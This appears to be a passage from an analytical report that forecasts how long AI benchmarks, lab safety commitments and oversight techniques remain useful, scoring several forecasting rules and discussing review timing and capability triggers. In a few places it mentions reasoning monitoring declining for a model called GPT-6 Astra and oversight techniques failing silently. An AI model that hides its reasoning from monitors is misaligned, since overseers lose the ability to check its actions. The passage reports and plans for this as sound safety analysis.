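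A logarithmic score uses the whole forecast. For a case that ended, it is −ln f, where f is the probability density the forecast gave to the actual remaining life, so lower scores are better. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) points out that proper scores test both calibration and the ability to tell short-lived cases from long-lived ones. In the two-forecaster example, Gott's rule scores 0.42 worse on average, so the informed forecaster typically gave 1.5 times as much probability density to the actual outcome.

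For a censored case, the score is −ln S, where S is the forecast probability of lasting at least as long as the case is known to have lasted. For example, Humanity's Last Exam was still unsaturated at 11 months old. Applied when it was six months old, Gott's rule gave a probability of 6/11, or 55%, that it would last that long, for a score of 0.61. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score stays proper if censoring is unrelated to lifespan after accounting for the features the forecaster knows. Some other scores also need an estimate of how often cases drop out of the records at each age. In the paper's simulations, scores weighted using the forecast under test sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

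### Four benchmarks at three ages

The following comparison is this report's own calculation. It covers four benchmarks launched since late 2023 for which we know roughly when they stopped being useful. GPQA Diamond lasted at most 30 months, ARC-AGI-2 at most 20, SWE-bench Verified about 18 and METR's task suite about 14.

The Lindy estimate is simply the benchmark's age. The constant-hazard forecast uses only earlier benchmarks and what was known about them by the forecast date. By March 2026, MMLU, MATH and SWE-bench Verified had ended after 55, 57 and 18 months. ARC-AGI-1, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam were last known to be running at 73, 28 and 11 months. That makes 3 endings in 242 months, a hazard of 0.0124 a month and a median of 0.693/0.0124, or 56 months. (MMLU's end is April 2025, because GPT-4.1 is the first model above 90% on a list of scores by the newsletter Understanding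 AI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also treats scores above 90% as saturated.)

The threshold model draws a straight line from the best result at launch to the best result on the forecast date and extends it to the end point. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists best scores of 42% at launch and 62% a year later. Guessing gives 25%, so the calculation rescales scores as Epoch AI does, making guessing worth zero. The two scores become 23% and 49%, with logits of −1.23 and −0.03, a rise of 0.10 a month. The 90% end point has a rescaled logit of 1.87, which the line reaches 19 months after the forecast date.

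For METR's suite, the line plots doublings of the time horizon. The horizon rose from 59 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes in the first six months, or 1.2 doublings. The 16-hour limit was another 2.8 doublings away, which would take 14 months at that pace.

| Benchmark and age | Lindy estimate | Constant hazard | Threshold model | Actual remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 6 months | 6 | no endings yet | 33 | at most 24 |
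| GPQA Diamond, 12 months | 12 | no endings yet | 19 | at most 18 |
| GPQA Diamond, 24 months | 24 | 127 | 3 | at most 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 6 months | 6 | no endings yet | – | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 months | 12 | 137 | – | 6 |
| METR's suite, 6 months | 6 | 154 | 14 | 8 |
| METR's suite, 12 months | 12 | 56 | 1 | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 6 months | 6 | 154 | – | at most 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 12 months | 12 | 56 | – | at most 8 |

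All figures are in months. A dash means that the scores needed for the threshold model were not available for those dates.

If the upper limits are taken as the actual dates, the Lindy estimate was too short for every benchmark at six months and too long in four of five cases at 12 and 24 months. Across all nine forecasts, it was too short five times and too long four times, so it appears almost perfectly calibrated when the ages are pooled. On the five forecasts the threshold model could make, its average error was 4 months, compared with 11 for the Lindy estimate.

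The constant hazard did far worse than either, with an average error of about 107 months. It relied on old benchmarks that were too hard for models for years, and the pool probably lacks others that saturated early. Even if the pool was missing two benchmarks that each ended after 36 months, adding them would only have cut the forecast from 137 months to 62.

Measuring exposure in AI progress instead of months improves the forecast somewhat. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and its frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the six earlier benchmarks were exposed to a combined 147 points of progress, and three of them stopped being useful. That gives a median useful life of 34 points, or 29 months at the recent pace. This forecast is half as long as before but still far too long for METR's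 suite, which had two months left.

All three methods can be compared by logarithmic score on three of the forecasts, GPQA Diamond at 24 months and METR's suite at 6 and 12 months. The threshold model needs a spread around its median for this, and a log-normal curve with about two thirds of outcomes within a factor of two of the median is a reasonable choice. With that spread, the average scores are 2.5 for the threshold model, 3.3 for the Lindy estimate and 5.0 for the constant hazard, where lower is better. On average, the threshold model gave the actual outcomes about 2.3 times as much probability as the Lindy estimate did.

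These results come from very few cases. The threshold model covers only two benchmarks, and a method with no real advantage would beat the Lindy estimate on both about a quarter of the time. Choosing only benchmarks that have ended also makes short forecasts look more accurate. The threshold model uses some hindsight, since METR did not announce the 16-hour limit until the suite reached it. Without the correction for guessing, the model's first two forecasts for GPQA Diamond would have been 47 and 25 months instead of 33 and 19.

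The failure of the constant hazard is clearer, because the choice of end point can't easily explain errors of several years. But that failure is due to this small pool of old benchmarks, not to hazard models in general.

The threshold model also has weaknesses. Its forecast for GPQA Diamond at six months was too long, partly because progress sped up when reasoning models arrived that September. A benchmark's ceiling may also be lower than it looks. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers, so the highest valid score was about 57%, and a 90% threshold was out of reach. Estimated ceilings can be unreliable too. Krakauer's best-fit curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%, but the one for the coding test HumanEval levels off at 104%, which is impossible.

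### Commitments and oversight techniques

The nine dated promises by Anthropic and OpenAI follow the same pattern. Eight reached six months, and the Lindy estimate at that age was too short for seven of them. Seven reached 12 months, and the estimate was too long for five. Of the two that reached 24 months, the estimate was too long for the pause promise, and the promise to keep an officer responsible for the policy is still in force.

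The constant-hazard model predicted the pause promise's remaining life better than the Lindy estimate did. When the promise turned 24 months old in September 2025, six of the other promises had ended in 107 months of combined observation. That rate gives a median remaining life of 12 months. The Lindy estimate was 24 months, and the promise actually lasted another 5. But the six endings came from only four decisions, and the list is biased towards promises that changed.

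Nobody can score forecasts for oversight techniques yet, because there is no agreed date on which any of them stopped being useful. When readable reasoning was 12 months old, the Lindy estimate was that it would stay useful for another 12. That forecast was exactly right if the decline OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra counts as the end, but too short if monitoring is still useful. Forecasters could avoid this ambiguity by agreeing in advance on a test and a failing score.

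### The best rule depends on the distribution

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, explain why no single rule is best in every case. Like Gott, they assume that people come across things at random moments. They then use the median as the best guess for a total, given the amount so far.

| How totals are distributed | Best guess | Example |
|---|---|---|
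| Power law | A fixed multiple of the amount so far | A film will earn 1.5 times its takings to date |
| Erlang (a hump with an exponential tail) | The amount so far plus a constant | A pharaoh will reign another 6.5 years |
| Bell curve | Near the average at first, then a little above the amount so far | A man of 39 will live to about 75 |

For a power law in which the probability of a total T is proportional to 1/T^γ, the predicted total is 2^(1/γ) times the present age. Gott's rule, which doubles the present age, is the case γ = 1. For film takings, γ is about 1.7.

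The researchers asked 350 students for such guesses. For lifespans, film lengths, film takings, poems and terms in Congress, the typical answers were indistinguishable from the best possible ones, and a single rule like Gott's could not explain them. Their answers for pharaohs' reigns had the right pattern but were too high. The students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, which implies another 12.4 years for a sitting pharaoh instead of 6.5.

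A forecaster could easily make the pharaoh mistake with AI by choosing a sensible curve but taking its scale from benchmarks launched in 2020 or from national constitutions. The choice of curve matters too. If a benchmark's difficulty is known and progress is steady, its lifespan should roughly follow a bell curve, so the forecast of its remaining life should shrink as it ages. A power law may be more suitable for a mixed collection of promises about which little is known.

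### Combining age with past cases

Forecasters don't have to choose between a thing's age and the record of similar things. Suppose its hazard λ is constant but unknown, and describe the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers with a shape a and a rate b. Averaging exp(−λt) over this distribution gives

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post also called *The Lindy Effect*, shows how simple the updating is: surviving to age t just adds t to b. Past cases work in a similar way. Each one that ended adds 1 to a and its lifespan to b, while a censored case adds only its age to b. For something of age t, the median remaining life is then

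(b + t) × (2^(1/a) − 1).

With a = 1, this equals b + t, so a small b gives nearly the Lindy estimate. The table starts from a = 1 and b = 1 month and adds the recent benchmarks one step at a time.

| Evidence so far | a | b | Median remaining life at 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 1 | 1 | 13.0 months | 25.0 months |
| SWE-bench Verified ended at 18 months | 2 | 19 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
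| METR's suite ended at 14 | 3 | 33 | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| GPQA Diamond ended at 30 and ARC-AGI-2 at 20 | 5 | 83 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam unsaturated at 11 | 5 | 94 | 15.8 | 17.5 |

Age affects the forecast most when few past endings are on record. With none, an extra year of age adds 12 months to the forecast. With four, it adds less than two months. With 40 and the same average lifespan, it would add about a week, and the forecast would settle near 14 months, the median for the fitted rate.

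The method still depends on the reference class. Adding MMLU, MATH and ARC-AGI-1 to the last row raises the forecast at 12 months from 16 months to 30. The method also assumes that the hazard doesn't change. Dorsch warns that this assumption fails for things that wear out, such as cars. It also fails for a benchmark whose scores are approaching the ceiling.

### When to replace something that still works

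A lifespan forecast is useful mainly for deciding when to act. Suppose a planned replacement costs c, while a failure in use costs a larger amount K, because people rely on bad results before a new tool is ready. If the owner replaces the tool at age R, or when it fails if that comes first, the average cost per month is

(c × S(R) + K × (1 − S(R))) / A(R),

where A(R) is the area under the survival curve up to R, which equals the average time in use. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, and that gives the condition

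h(R) × A(R) − (1 − S(R)) = c/(K − c).

Under a constant hazard, the left side is zero at every age, so it never reaches the positive number on the right. Under a falling hazard, it drops below zero. In both cases early replacement doesn't pay, because the new tool would be at least as likely to fail as the old one. Only a rising hazard can produce a best replacement age. These are the results for a Weibull curve with k = 2 and a median life of 18 months:

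| Cost of a failure compared with a planned replacement | Best replacement age | Chance that the tool still works then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months | 30% |
| 5 times | 11 months | 77% |
| 20 times | 5 months | 95% |

In the middle row, planned replacement costs about 28% less than waiting for failures. An owner facing the highest failure costs should replace tools so early that they nearly always still work.

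This calculation assumes that the owner notices a failure at once. Oversight techniques can fail silently, so their owners need review dates even when early replacement doesn't pay. Let a review cost r, let an unnoticed failure cost u a month, and let reviews happen every τ months. A failure goes unnoticed for about τ/2 months on average, so the monthly cost is roughly r/τ + h × u × τ/2. It is lowest when

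τ = √(2r/(h × u)).

With a hazard of 0.05 a month and u equal to twice r, the best interval is about four and a half months. If the hazard falls to a quarter of that level, the interval doubles. A tool that follows the Lindy pattern therefore needs less frequent reviews as it ages, but never stops needing them.

### Calendar dates and capability triggers

A review can happen on a fixed date or when AI reaches a set level of capability. For benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the start how they will revise, expand or retire a test once it no longer distinguishes the leading models. But if a replacement takes time to build, work on it has to begin before the test reaches that point.

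METR's suite shows how much the choice between a scheduled date and a trigger can matter. Suppose a successor takes nine months to build. In March 2025, a planner using METR's seven-month doubling time would have expected the suite to last 28 months and scheduled work to begin in October 2026, five months after the suite reached its limit. The planner could instead have decided to start work when the best time horizon reached a set level. At a four-month doubling time, nine months is 2.25 doublings, so that level would have been about 3.4 hours, which models passed between August 2025 and February 2026. Even with the seven-month doubling time, it would have been 6.6 hours, which models had also passed by February 2026.

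Safety arguments often assume that a model can't do something, so they are well suited to triggers based on capability. The trigger must leave a margin for progress between tests. If an argument holds up to a horizon of eight hours and capability doubles every four months, the trigger should be 4.8 hours with tests every three months, or 2.8 hours with tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024. A sudden jump, like Astra's in work without written reasoning, could still exceed either margin. An argument with several assumptions needs a trigger for each, because it fails as soon as any one of them does.

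Laws more often set reviews by date. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces a review but also adds to the law's hazard. If a law needs renewal every three years and each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the clause adds about 0.07 a year, roughly the rate at which listed companies disappear. The added risk may be worthwhile for a fixed compute threshold, which becomes less suitable as models change. For a rule whose hazard is falling, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force by default would be better, because a deadlocked legislature could otherwise end a rule that still worked.

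Triggers also depend on someone measuring capability honestly, and a company can rewrite a trigger just before it applies, as Anthropic did with its security standard for insiders. A trigger based on a benchmark score stays useful only as long as the benchmark does. This is a concern for regulators because Akhtar and colleagues list the classification of models with systemic risk, under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, among the decisions that rely on benchmarks.

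Reviewing a benchmark on a set date or when scores reach a threshold, whichever comes first, covers more kinds of failure than using either trigger alone. A 90% threshold would not have caught the faulty tests and memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI abandoned the benchmark before any model scored that high. Reviewing its tasks every six months might have exposed these problems earlier.
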